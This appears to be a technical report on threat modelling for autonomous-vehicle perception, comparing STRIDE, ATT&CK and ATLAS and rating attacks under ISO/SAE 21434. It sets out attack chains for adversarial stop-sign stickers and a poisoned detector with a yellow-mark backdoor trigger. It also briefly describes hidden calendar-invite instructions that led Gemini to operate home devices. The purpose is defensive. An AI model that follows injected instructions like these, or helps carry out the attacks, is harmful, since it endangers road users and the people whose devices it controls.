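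Interference of this kind usually covers an area, so a delivery van that drives through it receives the same bad signals as the intended target. The van's makers should therefore plan for F2 to fail even if they think nobody has a reason to attack it. This reasoning doesn't apply to stickers or lasers, which someone has to aim at a particular sign or sensor.

### How intruders have reached physical processes

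ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as "grounded in real-world observations", gives some idea of how people try to disrupt machines. According to MITRE, v20 added campaigns against US water utilities. The new techniques in the industrial matrix concern execution (running code on a victim's equipment) and command and control (directing that equipment from elsewhere), both of which an intruder does after getting in.

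The older industrial cases follow the same pattern. The student in Łódź sent false commands to tram tracks, and the adversary at Maroochy sent false data to pumping stations by radio. Neither had to make a working sensor misread its surroundings. On the reference vehicle, the nearest equivalents to these attacks are false messages on F5 or F7.

An intruder who can command a pump directly has little reason to deceive the sensor beside it, since the command has a more predictable effect. This may not be true of vehicles. A water utility's equipment is often reachable over a network while its sensors are behind a fence, but a car's sensors are exposed to anyone near the road. An attacker who can't get into the car's network may find it easier to manipulate the road scene its sensors observe.

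The closest example in ATLAS to an AI system moving something physical is an exercise with Google's assistant Gemini. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach hid text instructions in calendar invitations and, without deceiving any sensor, got the assistant to operate connected windows, boilers and lights.

The number of techniques in a case is a poor guide to the attacker's skill. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used ATT&CK to classify the behaviour of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to its summary, published by the trade-news site IT-Online, the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. All of them had an AI model to do technical work for them, so the gap may be wider among attackers without one. Still, an attack on the detector that needs only a few ATLAS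 entries is not necessarily the work of an amateur.

### Rare attacks or unrecognised ones

The lack of recorded attacks on vehicle perception may mean that such attacks are very rare or that they happen without anyone recognising them.

Motive favours the first explanation. The frauds in California and Shanghai brought in millions, and the phishing pages existed to steal passwords. Making a stranger's car miss a stop sign normally earns an attacker nothing, and someone who simply wants to cause a crash can use cruder methods. Owners who want to cheat an insurer may be an exception. Sheik and colleagues' comparison of research with 63 real attacks also fits this explanation, since sensors stood out only in the research.

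How the recorded incidents were discovered favours the second. Norton found the altered logos because the detection system kept logs, and McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. All seven incidents in the table were reported by companies or software projects that study attacks or run the affected service. After an unneeded stop by the reference vehicle, nobody could tell from its event log whether the cause was a laser attack, a reflection or a detector fault.

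A lack of places to report attacks probably doesn't explain why so few are recorded. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) describes new contribution tools that make it easier for outsiders to propose case studies. But a manufacturer can't submit an attack that it has recorded as a sensor fault, and it may not want to publicise one that it has recognised.

The two explanations predict different results if makers start to keep the raw camera and LiDAR data from the seconds before each unexplained stop.

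| What a maker could check | If attacks are rare | If attacks go unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of unexplained stops | Mostly glare, dirt, reflections and unusual objects | Some altered signs or laser returns with no natural source |
| Where and when errors occur | They follow road layout, weather and the angle of the sun | Some clusters begin and end abruptly, without a change in conditions |
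| A return visit to the same place | The error usually recurs in similar conditions | Some errors vanish because the attacker has removed the equipment |
| Better logging across the fleet | More explained faults, hardly any confirmed attacks | A rise in confirmed attacks, including in old recordings |

None of these indicators is conclusive alone. A temporary roadworks sign can also cause errors that start and stop abruptly, and a sticker may stay in place for months.

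Motive seems the stronger argument for now, at least for attacks by strangers on ordinary cars. But it supports only a guess about frequency, because hardly anyone has examined the relevant data. A modest audit would help. If a maker examined the full recordings of 3,000 randomly chosen unexplained stops and found no attack, it could be 95% confident that the share of attacks among such stops is below about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise an attack. That is reasonable for an infrared pattern on a sign, which shows up in the image, but doubtful for a laser that removes points from a LiDAR scan and leaves only a gap.

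## How complete and consistent analysts' threat models are

Analysts can overlook threats when they study a vehicle's diagram. Researchers can count the missed threats by giving several teams the same design and comparing each team's list with one prepared by experts. Several groups have done this for STRIDE, mostly with students who analysed a publishing system or a smart home.

### Precision and recall

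Researchers score a threat list by its precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and its recall, the share of existing threats that the list includes. Suppose experts agree that 20 threats apply to the reference pipeline, and a team reports 10 threats, of which 8 are correct. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.8, and its recall is 8/20, or 0.4. A manager who checks only the reported threats would find that most are correct but would not discover the 12 that the team missed.

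Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, found much the same pattern among 57 master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams applied STRIDE per element to an online newspaper system, using Microsoft's threat trees as a guide. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

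Teams varied widely around these averages, with one finding 53 of 55 applicable threats and another 8 of 60. The median recall, calculated from the published results for each team, is only about 0.26. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more threats. Most students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more.

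In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31, which matched the earlier pattern, but there were only four teams.

Under a shortcut called reduction, the students did not have to repeat a threat for every similar part of the diagram. Without it, Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one analyst would need up to 26 working days for the largest diagram, which had 26 elements. The reference pipeline has 24 elements, so a vehicle team would also have reason to use reduction, but it should be careful about which flows it groups. Eavesdropping is much the same threat on F4 and F5, but tampering with F1 needs different defences from tampering with F10.

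### Relying on the checklist alone

A team with a recall of 0.36 would find about 7 of 20 threats to the reference pipeline. It would not defend against the other 13, test for them or discuss them in reviews. A completed checklist shows that the team considered the prompts, but is weak evidence that no other threats exist.

A second team working separately should find some of the threats the first team missed. If the two teams' omissions were independent, they would together find 1 − 0.64², or 59%, of the threats, and three teams would find 74%. The real gain would probably be smaller because teams tend to overlook the same kinds of threat. The first ten teams missed more denial-of-service threats than any other kind, almost three times as many as they correctly identified.

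STRIDE can be worth using despite its low recall. Before their STRIDE analysis, the four third-year teams wrote login and access requirements that simply assumed some form of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. Scandariato and colleagues call this observation preliminary. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from spending longer on the system.

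### Per element or per interaction

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018), 110 master's students in 27 teams analysed a smart-home monitoring system. Some teams examined it one element at a time and others one interaction at a time. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs.

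| Study | STRIDE version | Teams | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | Per element, older version | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Per element | 14 | About 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Per interaction | 13 | About 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.27 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Per element | 12 | 0.40 | Not measured | 2.5 |
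| Mbaka and Tuma | Per interaction | 10 | 0.43 | Not measured | 3.57 |

Results can be safely compared only within a study, because the studies differ in their systems, time limits and marking rules. In the 2018 experiment, recall was the only one of the three measures that differed statistically significantly, and it was higher with STRIDE per element than with STRIDE per interaction. The gap was widest for denial of service, where recall was 0.55 with the per-element method and 0.34 with the per-interaction method. This may be partly because the per-interaction chart gives a smaller share of its space to that threat type. The per-interaction chart is also harder to use.

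Mbaka and Tuma found no significant difference in precision or speed between STRIDE per element and STRIDE per interaction, but their data were too weak to show that the two perform equally well. They did not measure recall, so the evidence that STRIDE per element has an advantage there comes from only one experiment. STRIDE per interaction may still help analysts identify forged satellite signals on F2, but the students who used it did not produce more complete threat lists overall.

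One pair in the replication submitted 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones. Mbaka and Tuma explain that some teams listed many threat categories without describing how an attack would happen, and the markers counted all of these entries as wrong.

The students in the 2018 experiment did best on data flows that cross a trust boundary, although they were unsure where to draw the boundaries. Analysts may therefore do worse on F3, F4 and F5, which don't cross one.

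Precision and recall also treat all threats as equally important, so a leaked log counts as much as a brake takeover. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, including co-authors from Volvo Group and Zukunft Mobility, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE in two industrial case studies. In eSTRIDE, analysts consider risk from the start instead of at the end. Both groups found the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE participants found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect. An earlier paper with the same title (2019), which covers a single case, adds that the participants who left risk until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The eSTRIDE result is probably more useful for a vehicle team with one afternoon, though two case studies aren't enough to be sure.

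### Whether analysts choose the same label

Experts can agree closely when they settle the rules first. Two of the researchers in the newspaper study marked the teams' reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats. Because they had already decided together which threats applied, this result is only weak evidence that two analysts would give an unfamiliar attack the same label.

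Published sources classify a stop sign altered with stickers as spoofing, tampering or neither, which suggests that analysts would often disagree on the STRIDE category of a perception threat. Such disagreement would also distort a study of accuracy. Both smart-home experiments counted a threat as correct only if it was in the right STRIDE category, so a team could describe the stop-sign attack correctly and still be marked wrong for calling it spoofing if the expert had classified it as tampering. For perception threats, markers should score the description separately from the label.

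MITRE's work on "ambiguous techniques" in ATT&CK addresses uncertainty about intent rather than this kind of disagreement. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* defines an ambiguous technique as one whose observable traces are not enough to establish malicious intent. Two analysts may agree that they are looking at a remote login and still not know whether the user is an administrator or an intruder. The problem is common when intruders use tools that are already on the victim's computers.

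The project's first release (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2025) used the context of an action to help defenders judge intent. The second (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026) added a score for confidence in the result and the minimum data a defender needs to detect a technique. The partners were banks, a healthcare company and technology firms, so nobody tested the method on vehicles. The idea still suits an unexplained stop, for which the minimum data would include the raw recordings missing from the event log.

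None of the studies described here gave several analysts the same account of an attack and compared the ATT&CK or ATLAS identifiers they chose, which would measure how well analysts agree on labels. In ATLAS, even choosing between a parent entry and its sub-technique can matter, because the two may have different maturity grades.

### Threats that the diagram hides

In the 2018 experiment, Tuma and Scandariato measured each team's recall against a reference list built for that team's diagram, so recall didn't fall when a team missed threats to a component it had forgotten to draw. That was fair to the students, who had detailed documents and made few mistakes in their diagrams. In the published vehicle threat models, however, the diagram largely determined whether anyone considered the detector.

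Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2024), in *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, reviewed 15 articles selected from several hundred search results (428 according to the abstract, 366 according to the results section). Four of the 11 non-review articles used STRIDE. Huang and colleagues argue that data flow diagrams represent deployment and security information poorly, and that it is sometimes impossible to draw an accurate one for a system with physical parts. They also point out that STRIDE's categories don't cover physical consequences. Their argument draws partly on earlier work, and they did not measure how many threats analysts miss because of the diagrams.

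The reference pipeline supports their case. F1 shows that light reaches a camera, but not the camera's exposure time or whether it has an infrared filter, and the infrared attack on road signs depended on both. The diagram also doesn't show whether the detector and the planner share a computer, so an analyst can't tell whether an intruder who controls one also controls the other. Huang and colleagues recommend involving physical-security and domain specialists. Adding notes to the diagram may also help. *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2021) found that software could help analysts overlook fewer design flaws once diagrams recorded the types of data and existing security measures.

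Huang and colleagues also warn that teams usually model threats early in development, but the systems stay in use for years. A vehicle's detector may change several times a year through F10, so a threat model written before launch may describe a detector that no vehicle still runs.

### Language models as assistants

A language model can list threats much faster than 1.8 an hour, but someone still has to check whether the list is correct and complete. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool that generates STRIDE threats, maps them to ATT&CK and draws on current vulnerability data. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The generated threats were easier to read than the experts' and similar in meaning, and the tool successfully mapped 85.4% of threats to ATT&CK techniques.

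Similarity in meaning is a weak test for sensor attacks. Grofsky measured it by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists with cosine similarity. "A laser makes the LiDAR report a car that isn't there" would probably score as very close to "a laser stops the LiDAR from reporting a car that is there", although a detector that resists one attack may be weak against the other. Some close matches are also to be expected because there were more than 30 generated threats for every expert one. A high mapping rate isn't necessarily good either, because some attacks on F1 have no suitable entry in ATT&CK and are best left unmapped.

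In *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk*, Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2026) present ASTRAL, a tool for modelling threats when documents are missing. It reads an incomplete diagram, describes the system in text, generates threats and attack paths, and then estimates risk. They tested it on several cyber-physical systems by switching off parts of the tool and measuring how much the results deteriorated. They also asked 14 experienced practitioners for their opinions, which were favourable. The first test compares ASTRAL only with weaker versions of itself and the second measures trust, so neither gives a recall figure to compare with the students' 0.36.

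ASTRAL's instructions also limit how complete its list can be. They call for three or four scenarios in each of seven categories (STRIDE's six plus lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from one computer to another). That allows at most 28 scenarios for a whole system, whereas STRIDE per element produces 88 prompts for the reference pipeline alone. A more promising instruction is for the model to list missing facts that would improve the threat model. On the reference pipeline, a good answer would include the infrared filter.

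ASTRAL's risk estimates look more precise than they are. For malware that cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine, it estimated a 34.04% probability of a successful attack and a 62.04% probability of severe impact, which multiply to an overall risk score of 21.12%. The calculation partly uses published scores for known software flaws. No such score exists for a road sign with stickers on it, so an analyst would have to guess one, and the tool would still report the result to two decimal places.

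Both sets of results are already dated as a guide to what language models can do. Grofsky wrote AegisShield's prompts for OpenAI models available by 2025, and Huang and colleagues mainly used Mistral Medium 3.1, also from 2025. Newer models may read diagrams better and suggest better threats, but they would not fix the scoring, so a team that wants to use one should test it against a list of known attacks on its own kind of system.

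### What carries over to perception

These findings probably apply to vehicle teams too. Analysts differ widely in which threats they find and often misjudge how complete their lists are, and these problems should be no smaller when the system uses a camera or LiDAR. Expertise mattered little in the industrial case studies, which is some evidence that the results aren't limited to students.

The recall figures do not carry over to perception pipelines, because Scandariato and colleagues counted omissions against Microsoft's threat trees, which describe attacks on software. A team could find every threat in those trees and still not think of an altered road sign. Recall on a perception pipeline could be lower than 0.36 if the reference list included attacks on the road scene, or higher if the team could consult ATLAS.

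None of these studies compared ATLAS, ATT&CK and STRIDE on the same pipeline, so they can't show which of the three helps analysts find the most threats. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar teams to one tool each and give them all the same diagram. The hardest part would be choosing the reference list of attacks for judging the teams' threat models. A list taken from ATLAS would favour the teams using ATLAS, so the researchers would need to take attacks from experiments and incidents, including some that none of the three tools describes well.

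## Building one threat model from the three frameworks

STRIDE, ATT&CK and ATLAS serve different purposes, so a team can use them together. It can search the data flows for threats with STRIDE, name the attacker's steps with ATT&CK and ATLAS, use a hazard analysis to work out what the vehicle does next, and rate the results to decide what to fix first. For the reference pipeline, this gives a six-step procedure.

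1. List the dangerous things the vehicle could do, such as driving past a stop sign.
2. Work back from each one to the command and the information that would cause it.
3. Go through the data flows with STRIDE and note how that information could become wrong.
4. Write down the attacker's steps in plain words, then add the closest ATLAS or ATT&CK identifier to each.
5. For each step, record what it depends on, which defence applies and what the defence leaves open.
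6. Rate impact and feasibility separately, and note the assumption that affects the rating most.

The dangerous outcome comes first because neither catalogue would lead an analyst from a wrong detection to a collision.

### Starting from an unsafe command

STPA-Sec is one way to carry out the first two steps. It is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst draws the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and asks when each command would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the planner's command to brake.

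| How the command is unsafe | Example | Information that would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The vehicle drives past a stop sign | No stop sign on F5 |
| Given at the wrong time | It brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind | A false car on F5 |
| Too late | It brakes after the gap has closed | Delayed LiDAR data on F3 |
| Ended too soon | It releases the brakes with a car still ahead | A track that the tracker has dropped |

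The analyst then asks why the planner would have the wrong information, and includes deliberate interference among the possible causes.

STPA-Sec is meant to find threats that attack catalogues miss, because an accident can happen while every component works as designed. Ma's *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving* describes an attack that enters at F2. The fusion software tolerates noisy measurements, so it accepts a forged satellite signal as valid, and the planner treats the resulting position as correct. A search for broken or compromised components would find none. With STPA-Sec, the analyst asks when a steering command would be unsafe, and answering that requires examining how the planner gets the vehicle's position.

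The method also applies to safety commands. Ma, a security engineer at the self-driving company PlusAI, points out that an attacker who knows what triggers a vehicle's safe stop can trigger it on purpose. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Safety and Security in Automated Driving* calls it surprising that an industry white paper lists an emergency stop as a "minimal risk" manoeuvre. The risk may be far from minimal if a lorry is close behind.

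However, STPA-Sec doesn't identify how an attacker would act. "No stop sign on F5" could result from a sticker, an infrared display, a poisoned model or an intruder who deletes the object from the list. The method doesn't show which of these is easiest or which have been tried, and a designer needs to know both to choose a defence. The catalogues supply part of this information, so they are more useful once the team knows which commands matter.

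### An altered sign at F1

In the first worked threat, an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign so that the detector doesn't report it. The hazard is that the vehicle enters a junction at speed while other traffic has priority. ATT&CK entries have no maturity grade, so the table gives grades only for ATLAS entries.

| Step and flow | STRIDE type | Entry and grade | Precondition | Consequence for the vehicle | Mitigation | What remains |
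|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain a similar detector (outside the pipeline) | None | Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), realized | A public model resembles the vehicle's | None yet | Keep the choice of base model private | Many detectors resemble each other |
| 2. Design a pattern (outside the pipeline) | None | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), realized | The pattern still works when printed and seen from a distance | None yet | Train and test the detector on altered signs | Patterns unlike those in training |
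| 3. Attach the stickers (F1) | Tampering with the sign | Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041), demonstrated | A few minutes beside the sign | The camera records an altered sign | Inspect signs | Alterations between inspections |
| 4. The detector misses the sign (F4) | None | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), realized | The error lasts for most of the approach | No stop sign on the object list | Compare with a map of known signs | New and temporary signs |
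| 5. Fusion doesn't correct the error (F5) | None | Manipulation of View (T0832), for the result only | No other source expects a sign | The planner has no reason to stop | Infer a likely stop from the junction's layout | Unusual junctions |
| 6. The planner doesn't brake (F6 and F7) | None | None | Crossing traffic is near | The vehicle enters the junction at speed | Separate emergency braking for crossing traffic | Traffic hidden until it is too late |

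"Tampering" in the third row is only one of the labels analysts have defended for an altered sign. The "realized" grade in the second row belongs to the parent entry and overstates the evidence for this step.

The catalogues describe the attacker's preparation better than the attack itself. Physical Environment Access would fit a laser or a projector equally well, and after the fourth row the only match is a loose one from the industrial matrix. The two rows with the weakest entries cover the steps that determine whether anyone gets hurt.

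### A stolen account and a poisoned model

The second threat leads to the same hazard. An intruder uses an engineer's account to plant the yellow-mark backdoor, and the maker delivers the poisoned model to its vehicles.

| Step and flow | STRIDE type | Entry and grade | Precondition | Consequence for the vehicle | Mitigation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log in to the backend with a stolen account | Spoofing | Valid Accounts (T1078) | The password is enough to log in | None yet | Require a hardware key | An insider with a genuine account |
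| 2. Add marked signs with false labels (F9) | Tampering | Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001); Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), realized | The account can edit images and labels | None yet | A second person approves each batch | Two people working together |
| 3. Training produces a model with a backdoor (training service) | Tampering | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), demonstrated | The tests contain no marked signs | None yet | Retrain on an older copy of the data and compare the models | A trigger that nobody tests |
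| 4. The maker signs and delivers the model (F10) | Tampering | Modify Firmware (T1693), by analogy | The release passes its checks | Every updated vehicle has the backdoor | Staged release and a tested rollback | The backdoor stays silent during the staged release |
| 5. Put a yellow mark on a stop sign (F1) | Tampering with the sign | Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041), demonstrated | A few minutes beside the sign | The detector reports a speed limit on F4 | Compare with a map of known signs | New and temporary signs |
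| 6. The planner doesn't brake (F5 to F7) | None | None beyond T0832 for the result | As in the first chain | The vehicle enters the junction at speed | As in the first chain | As in the first chain |

The first five steps all have an entry, and the STRIDE types clearly fit the backend steps. Defenders can also use ATT&CK to see how real intruders have used stolen accounts. The best place to stop this attack is probably the second step, because the maker's own signature protects the poisoned model after that.

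Even this chain runs out of useful entries at the same point as the first, so a team can fill the gap once and use the result for both threats.

### Recording the missing details

For the altered sign, the threat model needs to include the sensor type, the attacker's physical access and distance, how long the error has to last, the error's effect on sensor fusion and planning, and the resulting hazard. A team can keep these details in a local entry.

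| Field | Local entry for the altered sign |
|---|---|
| Local identifier | VEH-001 |
| Closest shared entries | AML.T0041 and AML.T0015, ATLAS release 2026.07 |
| Sensor type | Camera; LiDAR detects the board but generally not the print |
| Physical access and distance | Touches the sign once, then leaves; never touches the vehicle |
| Duration | From 60 m to 19 m before the junction, about 3 seconds at 50 km/h |
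| Effect on fusion | No second source reports a stop sign |
| Effect on planning | No stop in the planned path |
| Hazard | Enters the junction at speed while other traffic has priority |
| Local evidence | Not yet tested on this detector |

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and braking at 5 m/s² needs 13.9²/(2 × 5), or about 19 m, to stop. If the camera can normally read the sign from 60 m, the attack has to work over the first 41 m, which takes the vehicle about three seconds to cover. A correct reading at 10 m comes too late for the vehicle to stop, so a test that counts it as a failed attack would understate the hazard. Including the planner's reaction time would increase the stopping distance, so the attack could be slightly shorter.

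Local entries can cause trouble if they look like MITRE's. If a team invents a sub-technique called AML.T0041.001, MITRE may later give that number to something else. A few rules avoid this:

- Give local entries their own prefix, and put the closest shared identifier and its release in a separate field.
- Leave MITRE's maturity grade unchanged, and record the team's own test results separately.
- Use different local entries for a missed object and a false one.
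- When MITRE publishes a better match, add its identifier to the local entry without deleting the old one.

MITRE links its own catalogues in a similar way. A separate field connects the ATLAS technique for searching technical publications (AML.T0000) to ATT&CK's T1596. Two of the technique's three sub-techniques link to the same ATT&CK entry, so a link indicates a close match rather than an identical entry. A team that shares its threat model can therefore send the MITRE identifiers with a plain description, and an outsider's software will still recognise the identifiers.

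### Rating the two threats

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, rates the impact of an outcome from negligible to severe and the feasibility of an attack from very low to high. Together these ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the example values used here.

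| Factor | Points | Altered sign | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | Up to a month, 4 | Up to six months, 17 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | Expert, 6 | Expert, 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | Public, 0 | Confidential, 7 |
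| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Easy, 1 | Easy, 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | Standard, 0 | Standard, 0 |
| Sum | | 11 | 31 |
| Feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | High | Very low |
| Risk value for severe impact | High 5, medium 4, low 3, very low 2 | 5 | 2 |

The impact is severe in both cases because a collision at a junction can kill. The points are illustrative judgements that assume the sticker designer succeeds with a public substitute model and the intruder has to learn how the maker labels data and releases models. When steps in an attack need different levels of expertise, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives the whole path the highest level that any step needs.

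On these figures, the altered sign is far more urgent than the poisoned model. Any one of the changes below brings their risk values to within a point of each other, and making one change to each threat can reverse their order. For example, if designing the sticker takes up to six months and poisoning the model takes up to a month, the altered sign has a risk value of 3 and the poisoned model has a risk value of 4.

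| Changed assumption | New sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign: the attacker needs the maker's own, strictly confidential model | 22 | Low | 3 |
| Altered sign: the design takes up to six months | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Poisoned model: the attack takes up to a month | 18 | Medium | 4 |

The last change is plausible if the maker retrains and releases models every few weeks. An analyst could also argue that waiting for the next release shouldn't count as effort at all, since the attacker does nothing during that time.

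The choice of method matters even more. The standard's simplest method rates attacks only by their route, with network attacks rated high and physical ones very low. The poisoned model would then have a risk value of 5 and the altered sign 2, which exactly reverses the first result. It is debatable whether a sticker counts as a physical attack, because the attacker never touches the vehicle, but the other routes (network, adjacent and local) fit no better.

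Published ratings of camera attacks depend on similar choices. In *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) gave one sticker attack a risk value of 2, partly because the researchers behind it had full knowledge of the model, and gave a projector attack that needed no such knowledge a 5. They measured the window of opportunity by distance, so an attack from up to 100 m away gets no points and a remote one gets 10. They also left out elapsed time but kept the standard's limits for each feasibility level, which makes slow attacks look easier. Leaving out elapsed time would cut the score for the poisoned model above from 31 to 14 and raise its feasibility from very low to medium.

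Breier and Hou sensibly propose that a component should get no credit for resisting an attack until someone has shown that it does. They wrote this rule for attacks on vehicle electronics and say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation, but the same principle applies. The altered sign should keep its score of 5 until a test shows that patterns designed on public models fail against this detector.

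The poisoned model's low rating isn't a good reason to drop it. By Breier and Hou's test, a team can ignore an attack if an easier one causes all the same damage. The altered sign is no harder than the backdoor on any of the five factors, but it endangers far fewer vehicles. The impact rating doesn't show this difference because both attacks are rated severe, the highest level.

### Effort and false precision

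A team with one afternoon can't trace all 88 STRIDE prompts through two catalogues and a hazard analysis. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) leaves each team to choose techniques that suit its time, expertise and budget. Adapting the methods adds work. Benyahya (2024), in *An Enhanced Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that existing assessments of this kind weren't ready to use and didn't adequately cover highly automated vehicles.

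The best way to limit the effort is to trace only the threats that lead to a severe unsafe command. The other prompts can stay as single lines in a list. Many carmakers already have to do part of the work, because UN Regulation No. 155 requires a vehicle-level risk assessment to approve a new type of vehicle. Software can do some of the scoring. The tool in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores each attack method on the standard's five factors and combines the scores along the attack path. Its scores still depend on assumptions, such as that a public model is similar enough to the maker's.

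Adding more frameworks also doesn't help if the diagram is wrong. Ma describes an unprotected connection that would let any program on the vehicle's computer send messages to perception, planning and control. The risk assessment omitted it because it was two levels of detail below the architecture diagrams. All the methods in the combined procedure would miss it for the same reason, and the finished tables would make the analysis look more complete than it was. Ma recommends probing the real system before finalising the threat model, which would be a better use of time than adding a fourth catalogue.

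False precision is the more serious objection. Breier and Hou rated an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a boot or update check, such as the signature check on F10. The attack could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on whether the attacker was the first to try it and how much access they had. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure the effort of poisoning a road-sign classifier. They recorded 21 attack steps, 1,037 seconds of training and attack time, the computing resources and the damage, and concluded that no single number could represent the attacker's effort.

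A risk value can also fail to show whether anyone would notice the attack. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) attacked a simulated lane-keeping system by altering the message that reports the vehicle's position in its lane. The attacker learned the message's normal behaviour from recorded traffic and needed no confidential design data. The attack therefore scored 13 points lower than a version that needed such data, and because a lower score means an easier attack, its feasibility rating rose from low to high. The simulated car moved 1.25 m sideways and left its lane, while seven monitoring systems raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time. Cruder attacks set off alarms 66% to 100% of the time, yet four of them received the same top risk value. For this reason, ud din and Ahmed add measured detection to the rating,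 which helps only if the vehicle has a monitor that has been tested.

A team can keep the rating and avoid most of the false precision by reporting a range with the assumption behind each end. On the figures above, the altered sign ranges from 3 to 5 and the poisoned model from 2 to 4. Because the ranges overlap, the team can't use the rating to decide which threat to deal with first. It could instead compare how much effort the next action on each would take. Testing whether patterns from public models fool the detector would narrow the altered sign's range and needs only a few printed signs and a test track. Having a second person approve label changes takes so little effort that it is worth doing whether the poisoned model is a 2 or a 4.
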